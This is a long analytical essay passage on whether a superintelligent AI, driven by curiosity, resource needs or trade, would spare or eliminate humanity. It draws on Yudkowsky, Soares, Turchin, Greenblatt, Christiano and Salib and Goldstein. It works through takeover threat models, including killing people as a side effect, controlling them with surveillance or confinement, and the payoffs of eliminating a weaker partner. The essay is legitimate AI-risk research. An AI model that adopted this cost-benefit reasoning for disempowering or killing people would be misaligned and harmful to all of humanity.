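An observer can find out whether wealth causes trust by choosing ten poor towns at random and making them rich. If wealth has no effect on trust, about two of the ten will be trusting afterwards, as before. If wealth causes trust, about eight will be. If the observer thought the two hypotheses equally likely and then finds eight trusting towns, the odds are about 4,000 to 1 that wealth causes trust.

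The people in ten towns would have no complaint if an observer only watched them. But to check whether trust affects wealth, the observer might spread lies in ten rich towns and see whether they became poor.

A patient observer can sometimes work out causes without experiments. It may see which change came first, or use accidents, such as a gold strike that enriches a town whatever its people are like. A third variable can also help. If talent and luck are unrelated but both lead to fame, then among famous people the less talented will tend to be luckier, and this pattern shows the direction of causation.

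Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments an investigator needs when such patterns don't help. In each experiment the investigator sets some variables at random and watches the rest. With N variables, the numbers are:

**one variable at a time: N − 1 experiments (for N above 2)**

**any number at once: log₂ N + 1 experiments, rounded down**

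For a society with 1,000 features, the agent needs 999 experiments if it changes one feature at a time and only 10 if it can change as many as it likes. The second method is much faster because each experiment tests many pairs of features. The agent sets half of the features to random values and leaves the other half alone, then splits both halves again for the next experiment, and continues until, for every pair, some experiment has set one feature and left the other alone. If the agent can change at most ten features at a time, the paper's formula gives about 265 experiments.

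With two variables, the second formula gives two experiments, one of which is only watching. If the observer makes towns rich and sees no change in trust, it still doesn't know whether trust causes wealth or the two are unconnected. To find out, it has to look at some towns it has left alone.

These results assume that no hidden factor influences several of the variables, that no two variables influence each other, and that the investigator has enough data to detect every statistical relation. Trust and wealth very probably do reinforce each other, so a real society would be harder to work out. Still, the results weigh against relying on undisturbed observation. An agent in a hurry would rearrange about half of a society's features in each experiment, and a gentler one would need many more experiments.

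The essay is right that interference hides natural causes: when an investigator sets a variable, its usual causes no longer determine it, so towns that an alien has made rich can't show how towns normally become rich. A curious agent therefore has a reason to keep some people undisturbed as a control group, but much less reason to leave everyone undisturbed. If it experiments on 100 towns and compares them with 100 undisturbed ones, adding more undisturbed towns, however many, would reduce the error in the comparison by at most about 30%.

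### Agents that try everything

Some experiments destroy what they test, and the experimenter can't always tell beforehand which ones will. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that one kind of very thorough explorer can't avoid such experiments forever.

Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action and has to learn how its world works as it acts. They consider agents that are certain to end up acting as well as possible from their current situation, in every world a computer could simulate. An agent that has fallen into a pit, for example, only has to do as well as it can from there.

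This requirement forces the agent to keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a certain ledge five times, with poor results, and resolves never to do so again. In one possible world that matches everything it has seen so far, a sixth jump would bring the highest reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be acting as well as possible in that world. The same reasoning applies after the sixth jump, and to every other plan the agent could follow. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question.

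If every attempt has a 1% chance of causing some event, the chance that the event still hasn't happened is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. This leads to the theorem that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent will therefore either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues regard losing that ability as a serious incapacity in an advanced agent. The proof requires that the world offer no way of getting almost the highest possible reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

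The theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's history of actions and observations, so it applies to the end of humanity as well as the end of the agent. An agent of this kind would eventually either destroy humanity or lose the power to do so, perhaps because it had destroyed itself first. The theorem also applies to good events, such as a cure for cancer.

It doesn't specify when any of this will happen, and most agents don't meet its conditions. AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis, may stop exploring when a discovery becomes too unlikely to be worth the risk or the lost reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time or never give any. A sensible agent tries the second action early on. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing,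 the chance that the action will ever give a reward is below 1%, and the agent does better to give up on it.

Such prudence protects an agent from its own experiments because its future rewards depend on its survival. It protects other beings only as far as those rewards also depend on them. A prudent agent might refuse to test a new computer virus on its own hardware but be willing to test a biological virus on people.

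Cohen and colleagues propose a safer design, called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When exploring seems likely to teach it a lot, it tends to let a mentor, who could be human, choose the action. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee learns from what a living person decides to do in new situations, so an archive couldn't replace that person. But it needs only one mentor, and the probability that it consults the mentor falls towards zero as it learns. Its restraint also comes from its design, since an agent that simply wanted to know more would have no reason to wait for a mentor.

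### Fruit flies, infovores and relics

Musk's plan for xAI relied on curiosity to make an AI protect people. Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), answered that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI that finds flourishing humans interesting might also find suffering ones interesting, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also learn what it wanted to know about flourishing and move on. He added that scientists have occasionally kept colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, before returning to tests of how long rats struggle before they drown.

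Alexander thinks the AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, perhaps with people as crude as the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*. After a thousand years, it might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting than humans. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, run its simulations until it got bored, and finally take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

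Much of this is speculative and joking, and it moves too quickly from dissection to simulation. A few thousand bodies might show how neurons work, but they wouldn't show how a currency collapses or a language changes. To simulate those accurately, the agent would need good records of real societies and might have to watch some first. That could delay the vaporising, but it gives the agent no reason to call it off. The fruit fly example supports a limited form of restraint. Laboratories have bred fruit flies for more than a century, so scientific curiosity has preserved the species even though individual flies are used and discarded.

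Alexander also doubts that developers could make an AI curious in the way they intend. If they reward it for exploring, it might come to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. During training it would explore jungles and send probes to the moons of Neptune. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could be certain of every fact about an empty space. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children. An agent that wants to learn needs a world that still contains something unknown, but one that wants to be free of uncertainty can destroy whatever it is uncertain about.

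Özkural's *Godseed* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about curiosity, although it dismisses as unscientific the idea that a badly programmed AI could destroy the world. One goal Özkural considers for a very powerful AI is to maximise its wisdom, meaning the amount of true information it holds. He warns that this AI might torture people to measure how much pain they can tolerate. Depending on how its goal is defined mathematically, it might also become an "infovore" that devours whole star systems, digitises them and stores them in its archive.

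Özkural would give such an AI a second goal, such as preserving life, or a rule against interfering with other intelligent agents, which he calls a "prime directive". The complexity-preservation essay uses the same term for restraint that it expects curiosity to produce by itself, whereas Özkural thinks designers have to add the rule. He seems right, because a curious agent would have a standing reason to break the rule as he proposes to define it. The rule would require the AI to keep its actions statistically independent of what happens around the other agent, but an experiment is informative only if the experimenter's actions affect the subject.

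An AI might instead value people as part of its history. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* considers this very unlikely, and adds that valuing people this way wouldn't require keeping anyone alive and well. The AI could preserve human brains as if in amber, or store a file recording how everyone's atoms were arranged. The most plausible way its authors know for humans to live on after such an AI is for distant aliens to buy a copy of the file and run the people in it as a kind of zoo.

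Valuing people as relics could be a reason against leaving them free. A free society changes constantly, and an agent that treasured humanity as it was in 2026 would want to prevent that change, as museums try to do with their exhibits. The agent would have a reason to let people carry on only if it also valued their continuing history.

### How much of humanity a curious agent would keep

The degree of restraint that an agent has reason to show depends on what it is trying to find out.

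| What the agent wants to know | What it needs to keep |
|---|---|
| How humanity came about | Records, fossils and frozen samples |
| How human bodies and brains work | Samples and a few living people to experiment on |
| How societies work | Many communities, with some left alone as a control group, until it can simulate them accurately |
| What other human-like civilisations might do | Accurate simulations, or beings of its own design |
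| What the people now alive and their descendants will do if nobody interferes | A free and undisturbed society |

The agent needs to leave everyone alone only to answer the last of these questions. For that question it would also have to stay hidden, because people who knew they were being observed would behave differently. If those people were about to start a nuclear war, the agent could not intervene without spoiling the observation.

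## What it costs an agent to spare others

An agent that wants to see what a free humanity will do next has to leave people the Earth, so it can't use the Earth for anything else. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the opportunity cost. If a farmer earns $100 from a field of potatoes and could earn $150 from wheat, the opportunity cost of the potatoes is $150, and the farmer has a reason to replace them even though they are useful.

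Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values only knowledge. It gains 10 units of knowledge a year from studying a living Earth, and would gain 1,000 a year from the telescopes and computers it could build out of the same material. Studying the living Earth would have to yield more than a hundred times as much knowledge before the agent had a reason to leave humanity the whole planet, though a small reserve, as in the earlier examples, might still be worth the material it uses.

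### Useful, but not the best use

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think people would almost never be the best use of an AI's resources. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that loves symmetry. Such an AI could rearrange people's atoms into more symmetrical objects, or into factories for making them, even though human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make symmetrical things such as car wheels. Even if its taste in symmetry somehow favoured humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

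Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to chicken farming. Farmers keep chickens because nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs, but many keep them in miserable conditions, and breeders have given some meat birds such large breasts that they can't walk. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI. They expect people to fall far short of the maximum on any measure of truth the AI pursued. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* concludes that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

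This argument works well against an agent that scores everything on one scale and can build whatever scores highest, but it has little force against an agent that values only what arose without its help, since nothing it built would count. The argument also depends on the agent's engineering skill. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, notes that one big reason people haven't taken cows apart for spare parts is that they can't yet turn the parts into anything more useful than a cow. An AI might be in the same position with people until its technology improved. Soares adds that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses survive because some people like them.

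*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that farm animals suffer because people extract something valuable from them. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no such reason to mistreat them. This argument is a problem for the hope that curiosity will protect humanity, because a curious agent would have a use for people and so might have a reason to mistreat them.

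### The price of human atoms

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) accepts that people may be of only slight use to a superintelligence, but argues that their atoms are worth even less. By his figures, the International Space Station uses 300 tonnes to house six people. He assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tonnes a person, or about 100 billion tonnes for everyone alive. The Earth weighs some 60 billion times as much, and he counts it as half of the easily reachable solid matter in the inner solar system. Housing all of humanity in space would therefore take less than one part in 100 billion of that matter, and any benefit larger than this would justify using it.

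His own estimates show how much the price depends on what the agent keeps.

| What the agent keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Data about humanity | A few milligrams of computing material |
| A small group of people | A space station of a few thousand tonnes or less |
| Everyone alive, in space habitats | About 100 billion tonnes, or one part in 100 billion of the easily available solid matter |
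| The Earth as a planet | About half of the easily available solid matter |

Turchin thinks it safe to say that humans hold 1% of the total usefulness of everything available to the AI, but he gives no calculation. If he were right, the benefit would be worth a billion times the resources needed for the habitats, but still far less than the Earth. The first row is a bigger problem for his argument, because an agent that wants only knowledge would value living people only for what they add to such data.

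He still recommends that the AI keep the Earth, because it may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe and nobody knows which information will turn out to be critical. He also points out that the Earth's gravity makes it a worse place to mine than the asteroid belt. This would deter only an agent short of energy. Pulling the whole planet apart against its gravity would take roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week.

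### A hole in the Dyson sphere

People who stayed on Earth would also need sunlight. An agent that wanted as much energy as possible might build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches all of a star's light, but it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πr², where r is the Earth's radius. At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere with area 4πd².

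**Earth's share = πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d²**

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light.

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth merely because it would lose little by doing so. The essay responds to some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, who infer that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of the roughly $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he would hardly miss it. A superintelligence that left a hole for Earth in its Dyson sphere, a structure built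 around the Sun to capture its energy, would likewise lose a little energy, and would accept this only if it wanted something that the hole made possible.

Readers who discussed *The Sun is big* online objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so it would have been right to expect him to spare a little for the needy. Another reader noted that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which people grant more readily than a gift. Yudkowsky had already written that his comparison was narrow. In his view, Arnault can afford to spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

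The less an agent must give up to spare people, the weaker the reason it needs, though Yudkowsky is right that a small sacrifice is not itself a reason. An agent with even a slight interest in living people might be willing to give up the 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output that reach Earth. It might also find a way to give up less. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An agent that wanted people alive, and didn't mind where or how they lived, could feed them even if it took some of that sunlight for itself.

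*On Eating the Sun* raises the possibility that an agent would want the Sun's matter as well as its light. The theoretical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with the energy in its mass, and the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years. An agent that left the Sun shining would then have to forgo using that matter. It could instead take the Sun apart and light the Earth with a fusion lamp, which would use roughly four parts in a trillion of the Sun's mass over a billion years. The agent would still give up little, but people would depend on a lamp that it controlled.

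*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, written shortly after Yudkowsky's essay, describes the dispute as unresolved. It is hard to settle partly because neither side says how much the agent gains from each additional bit of energy.

### How an agent divides its budget

An agent that values several kinds of thing may have a fixed budget of energy to divide among them. If the value of each kind grows in proportion to the energy spent on it, the agent puts the whole budget into the kind that yields the most value per unit of energy, and nothing into a kind that yields 99.9% as much. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is most convincing for agents like this.

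Now suppose that the agent values each kind with diminishing returns, so that each further unit of energy adds less than the one before:

**total value = sum over all kinds of weight × √(energy spent on that kind)**

The agent does best when one more unit of energy would add the same value wherever it went. For each kind, that unit adds weight ÷ (2 × √energy), so each kind's energy has to be proportional to the square of its weight. If humanity has a weight of 0.001 and its only rival has a weight of 1, humanity receives about 0.001², or one millionth, of the budget, which is about 2,200 times the Earth's share of sunlight.

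Humanity's share of the budget depends heavily on the number of rivals. With ten rivals of weight 1, it is a ten-millionth, and with more than about 2,200, it is smaller than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. The next table repeats the calculation for other curves.

| How value grows with energy | Humanity's share with one rival | Rivals that push it below Earth's share of sunlight |
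|---|---|---|
| In proportion | Nothing | One is enough |
| Energy to the power 0.9 | 10⁻³⁰ | One is enough |
| Square root | One millionth | About 2,200 |
| Logarithm | One thousandth | About 2.2 million |

On the second curve, returns do diminish, but so slowly that humanity's share of the Sun's entire output would be less than a milliwatt. An agent's diminishing returns would therefore leave humanity a meaningful share only if they diminished quickly.

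This is an illustration, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have values of this form. It assumes that the agent can divide its energy budget as finely as it likes, that each kind has its own term in the sum, and that the agent has no reason to hurry. The square root also favours kinds with small weights, because its curve is infinitely steep at zero, so giving each kind at least a little energy is always worthwhile. If the curve started out less steep, a kind with a low enough weight could get nothing. Even if humanity's share were generous, the agent might give it to an improved version of humanity, or one that needs less energy, unless it valued the people who already exist.

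Yudkowsky argues that an agent with a hundred different desires probably has at least one that more energy would always satisfy slightly better, and that this is enough to make it want a Dyson sphere. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow that the agent would capture all of the star's light. It would leave a gap in the sphere if capturing the last bit of light added almost nothing to one desire, while letting it through kept alive something that another desire slightly favoured. An agent that stopped once it had enough would be safer still, but Yudkowsky warns that it might build a successor that never stops, because that is also a way of getting enough.

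The number of rivals for the same treatment may be a worse problem. In the discussion of *The Sun is big*, one reader imagined asking GPT-100, a distant descendant of today's language models, to spare the Earth. It replies that if it gives humans an Earth, all the GPT-99s will want one too, and then all the GPT-98s. An agent that can design new kinds of mind could easily come to value more than 2,200 of them. Another reader answered that humans have a special claim because they started the series. An agent might give extra weight to its origins, but it might be content with records of humans, as with Tyler's argument about studying them.

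### When others are a threat

People who are spared take up room, and they might also switch the agent off, fight it for resources or build a rival to it. Soares thinks the risk of a rival is reason enough for an indifferent superintelligence to kill everyone, because humanity would have just shown that it can produce a superintelligence and might produce another. He expects it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to stop every attempt.

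The threat from people an agent spares can easily outweigh the losses described above. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people left to themselves have a 1% chance of building a rival that would take half of everything the agent hopes to own. The agent's expected loss is then half a percent of that total, or about 11 million times the Earth's share of sunlight. If the agent can reduce the chance to one in a billion, the expected loss falls to five parts in ten billion, which is about equal to the Earth's share of sunlight.

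Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could achieve this reduction using much less than a trillionth of its resources, bringing the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion. Another participant reckoned that running several superintelligent police for every person would not take much energy compared with what the person's own body uses. The agent could confiscate weapons and advanced computer chips, or move people to a place they couldn't leave. Turchin argues that an AI with its own infrastructure, which no human weapon could damage, would have no reason to kill anyone for safety. He adds that an attempt at mass killing would increase resistance and make people more likely to switch the AI off.

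Killing people also takes resources, and the benefits may be small. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people fight very hard against being taken apart, while other raw materials can replace their atoms almost perfectly. Yudkowsky's point about Arnault applies here as well, since an agent that could kill people with few resources would not have a reason to kill them just because of that. But an agent that spared people would hardly have to leave them free. If it controlled them with several police for every person, it would also ruin the undisturbed society that a curious agent might have wanted to observe.

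All this assumes the agent is already secure. Turchin thinks the most dangerous AI is a young one, which has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent. It understands little, faces pressure from competitors, and may still be stopped by people. It doesn't yet have the resources to assign several police to every person, or a defence that no human weapon can damage. Human bodies might even be useful to it as a convenient source of carbon. Christiano also thinks weak AI systems are more likely than strong ones to kill many people during a takeover, because they may have no other sure way to remove the threat.

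In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin doubts that people would stand by while industrial growth killed them as a side effect. Because they would fight back, he expects a takeover to end in either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an agent may decide whether to spare people during an early conflict, before it has so many resources that keeping them alive would take only a small share.

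The argument from knowledge also has a problem with timing, because an agent has the most to learn from people when it is young, which is also when it has the most to fear from them. As it grows, it has less to learn and less to fear, and people's survival depends partly on which declines faster.

### Haste and rivalry

An AI's largest loss from keeping people alive may be time. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects that an AI expanding its industry as fast as possible would kill people as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans or stripping the biosphere for material. He estimates that keeping people alive through this would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the AI could use resources far beyond the solar system, he puts the loss at well under a billionth of all the resources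 AIs will ever reach. Keeping people only as software might reduce the loss to around a trillionth. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans.

When sparing others takes so little, even a very weak motive could be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance at about 85% that AIs that had taken power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and at about 20% that a small motive would not be enough. A reader of his notes put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Both were thinking of concern for people or payment from others, but a weak curiosity about people would face the same obstacles.

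Impatience is one obstacle to sparing others. Greenblatt says that small motives would fail if the AI would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. An agent would lose a millionth in a month if it discounted the future by just 0.0012% a year. At 1% a year, a modest rate by the standards of human investors, it would lose about 0.08%, more than 800 times as much. Turchin concedes that the Earth is doomed as a planet if an AI is in a rush to build a large Dyson sphere, and that even a benevolent AI might be in such a rush.

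Competition can force a patient agent to hurry. Suppose that two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month and later divide the resources in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for a month to protect people, its rival becomes twice as large, and its own share falls from a half to a third, a loss of a sixth of the total. Christiano considers conflict of this kind the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. If the AIs could make a binding agreement to wait, each would keep its half, and together they would lose less than a billionth of the resources.

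An AI that could not wait might look for something it could save quickly. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one participant describes how a stingy superintelligence could give humanity a future even though everyone now alive would be dead. It could keep only genetic data and internet archives, and later raise new humans in a society of AIs that pretended to be people.

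## When cooperation makes others worth more alive

People can help an agent as well as give it something to study. They can find answers it has missed, argue with it, and do work it would otherwise have to do itself. C stands for these gains in the earlier inequality, and they don't depend on curiosity. A paperclip maximiser with no interest in human life would still have a reason to spare people who helped it make more paperclips.

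### Partners who get stuck in different places

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model in which a less able partner can be more useful than a copy of the best one. As *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* explains, the searchers look for the highest value among many points on a circle. Each searcher can check only certain distances ahead, such as one, two and three places. It moves whenever it sees a higher value and stops when it sees none. Another searcher then continues from the same place, and the group stops when none of them can find a higher value.

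Suppose the first searcher reaches a value of 80 and the next three values are lower. It is stuck, as a thousand copies of it would be. A searcher that looks seven places ahead may do worse on average, but if the seventh value is 95, it can move the group there. In Hong and Page's simulations, ten searchers chosen at random reached about 94.5 out of 100, against 92.6 for the ten best. The best ones tended to look similar distances ahead, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also presented a theorem that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals.

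In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and objects that their theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. These assumptions guarantee that whenever the group is short of the best answer, someone in the pool can improve on it. A large enough random group includes all the necessary searchers, so it can't fail. The group of "best" individuals, drawn from a huge pool, consists of copies of a single searcher, which by assumption sometimes fails. Thompson also attributes the random groups' success in the simulations to randomness.

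*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replies that most of her objections are wrong, misleading or irrelevant, but finds considerable value in her discussion of randomness. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that diversity beat ability when volunteers guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, a random group tends to search more widely than a group of experts only under certain conditions, which include a problem with many false peaks and many search methods to choose from.

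Thompson's point about randomness weakens the hope that a superintelligence will keep people as partners, because a superintelligence can get randomness from a random number generator. It could also write a thousand different search programs. People would be worth keeping only if they thought in ways that it could neither design nor imitate, and if this helped with problems that it couldn't already solve. For some years, teams of a human and a computer beat computers playing alone at chess, but the programs are now so strong that human advice rarely helps.

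### Keeping a rival view alive

Disagreement can also protect a group from settling on a mistake. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in people's stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s two doctors in Australia showed that the idea was right. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) studies how a community can avoid such mistakes, using a model in which scientists learn from their own and their colleagues' results.

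In a simplified example, doctors know that an old treatment works for half of patients, but nobody yet knows that a new one works for 60%. Researchers try the new one on 20 patients and will abandon it for good if it helps fewer than half. If they pool their results, they have a 13% chance of abandoning the better treatment. If two teams instead treat ten patients each and don't hear about each other's results at first, each team has a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that both do is below 3%. A team that continues can later collect enough evidence to convince the other.

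This protection takes time. Zollman's earlier paper, *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), finds that more reliable communities are also slower to reach agreement. He also finds that a community can preserve rival views by limiting what its members hear or by starting them with extreme beliefs. If it does both, its members never stop disagreeing and so never settle on the better theory. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that measures to preserve disagreement can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

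*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examines the result and finds that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, for instance because the rival theories perform almost equally well and data are scarce. A superintelligence would face some such problems, and it and its copies might all make the same mistakes about them. But it could divide its copies into teams that didn't communicate, or give them different starting beliefs. It would need people only if their errors were more independent of its own than the errors of any system it could build.

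If people were useful in this way, the agent would have a reason to leave them some freedom, because a frightened adviser who repeats what the agent already believes adds nothing. However, an adviser needs only enough freedom to disagree about the question at hand, and the agent needs the advice only until it has settled that question.

### Trading with a less able partner

People might also have a place in an economy where AIs were better at every job. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer would lose $500 of legal work by doing the return herself, so hiring the accountant saves her $200. The accountant has what economists call a comparative advantage in tax returns, because she gives up less by doing them than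 the lawyer would.

Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and hires people to look after its computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 1,000 chip-hours a day and finds 100 primes with each. Steering the robots that repair its machines takes 200 chip-hours. People can do the repairs, though less efficiently, in return for medicines that take the AI 50 chip-hours to design. The AI could also seize the energy people use and run more chips with it.

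| What the AI does | Chip-hours left for primes | Primes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people and does its own repairs | 800 | 80,000 |
| Pays people to do the repairs | 950 | 95,000 |
| Seizes enough energy for 100 more chip-hours | 900 | 90,000 |
| Seizes enough energy for 1,000 more chip-hours | 1,800 | 180,000 |

The theory of comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade (the first two rows), but not that it is better than theft. The AI gains 150 chip-hours a day by trading, so it would do better to seize people's energy if that gained it more than 150. This could be true even if people produce much more than they consume, because the AI might produce more with the same energy.

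A partner's work can also become worth less than its upkeep. If better robots let the AI do the repairs in 10 chip-hours instead of 200, it would give the workers at most 10 chip-hours for doing them. The workers could not live on that if their food and housing used energy that could power 50 chip-hours. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade generally becomes more valuable as an AI becomes more capable, because it gives up more by spending time away from its favourite task. That holds if the AI improves much faster at finding primes than at doing repairs, but not if it improves at both at a similar rate.

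They accept that much depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by trading energy for their work. An AI short of energy would rather take over the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, and chips would then be scarce again. But making chips takes energy, land and factories, so an AI with enough time could turn the resources people use into more of what it lacks.

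### Cheating a partner and eliminating one

Trade is hard to start if either side can cheat. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale, the buyer and seller each gain 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gains nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both are better off if both are honest than if both cheat.

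If they expect to meet again, each can refuse to deal honestly with a partner who has cheated. An honest trader then gains 3 in every round, and a cheat gains 5 once and 1 in every later round. How these compare depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a gain in the next round is worth relative to the same gain now. Honesty pays if

**δ ≥ (gain from cheating − gain from honesty) ÷ (gain from cheating − gain after punishment)**

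The threshold here is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.5. Punishment always leaves a cheat worse off than honesty would have, so an agent that is patient enough will always do better by being honest.

An agent that eliminates its partner, however, has nobody left to punish it, and it can keep using what the partner owned. Suppose cooperation brings r in every round. Elimination brings a single windfall g, and also s in every round, starting at once, from the partner's former resources. Sparing the partner pays if

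**r ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ g + s ÷ (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1 − (r − s) ÷ g**

With r = 3, g = 5 and s = 2, the threshold is 0.8. If the agent needs a round to put the resources to use, so that s begins one round later, the threshold falls to two thirds. But if s is larger than r, elimination is worth more than cooperation however patient the agent is. With s = 4 and a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and elimination 25. For a more patient agent with a discount factor of 0.99, cooperation is worth 300 and elimination 405. So although patience makes cheating less attractive, it makes elimination more attractive when the agent gains more each round from using its partner's resources than from cooperating.

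### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so inferior in body and mind that they could never make us suffer for how we treated them, however badly. In his view, humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing that we had to respect. Hume thought that rules of justice bind us because they are useful, and we would gain nothing by following them towards creatures that couldn't resist us. The gentle treatment he called for depends on sympathy, so an agent without sympathy would not offer it.

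David Gauthier based a moral theory on mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). On his contractarian view, moral rules are limits that self-interested people would agree to accept because everyone does better when everyone keeps to them. He argues it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements with others who keep theirs, even when one could gain by cheating, because people can partly tell who is trustworthy and prefer to deal with those who are. This could support honesty even between people who will never meet again.

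Gauthier thinks cooperation can be expected to benefit everyone only if the parties' abilities are roughly equal or complement each other. Humans benefit from horses, he notes, but don't cooperate with them. If the stronger party gains most from coercion, then on his theory it has no reason to refrain. He also imagines masters who, to save the expense of overseers, free their slaves in return for a promise to go on serving. Once the overseers are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise. A powerful agent that wanted people's labour on terms they would never freely accept would therefore have to keep threatening them.

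Great inequality doesn't always rule out cooperation. Salib and Goldstein mention the cleaner fish that swim safely into the mouths of predators to eat debris from their teeth. The predator could eat the cleaner, but it would gain one small meal and lose a service it can't perform for itself. In the terms used above, g is small and s is zero. People would be in the same position as the cleaner fish if they did something for an AI that it could never learn to do or get from a machine.

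Writers on AI have asked how far such reasons would restrain a machine. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro warned that AIs without goals to the contrary would probably pursue resources as human sociopaths do. In a 2010 paper on Omohundro's argument, Carl Shulman discussed when an AI would therefore attack humans instead of cooperating with them. The choice depends on the AI's chance of winning as well as on what it would gain by winning. In the last example, elimination was worth 405 and cooperation 300. If a failed attack left the agent with nothing, attacking would be worthwhile only with at least a 74% chance of success.

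Salib and Goldstein suggest making an attack on people more harmful to the AI that launches it. People could, for example, prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Salib and Goldstein expect this to hurt AIs more than people, since most ordinary computing doesn't need such chips. People would then have a way to make an AI feel the effects of their resentment. The AI, however, would have a reason to build its own factories or disable the system before attacking.

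### Why bargains fail when power is shifting

Two sides that can hurt each other have a strong reason to bargain. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war in which each side has an even chance of winning everything and the fighting destroys 20% of the resources. Each side can expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so any peaceful division that gives each more than 40% is better for both.

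In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states nevertheless fight. One explanation is that each side hides or bluffs about its strength, hoping for a better deal. Another is that some things are hard to divide. A third is that a side that is growing stronger can't commit itself to honouring the bargain later.

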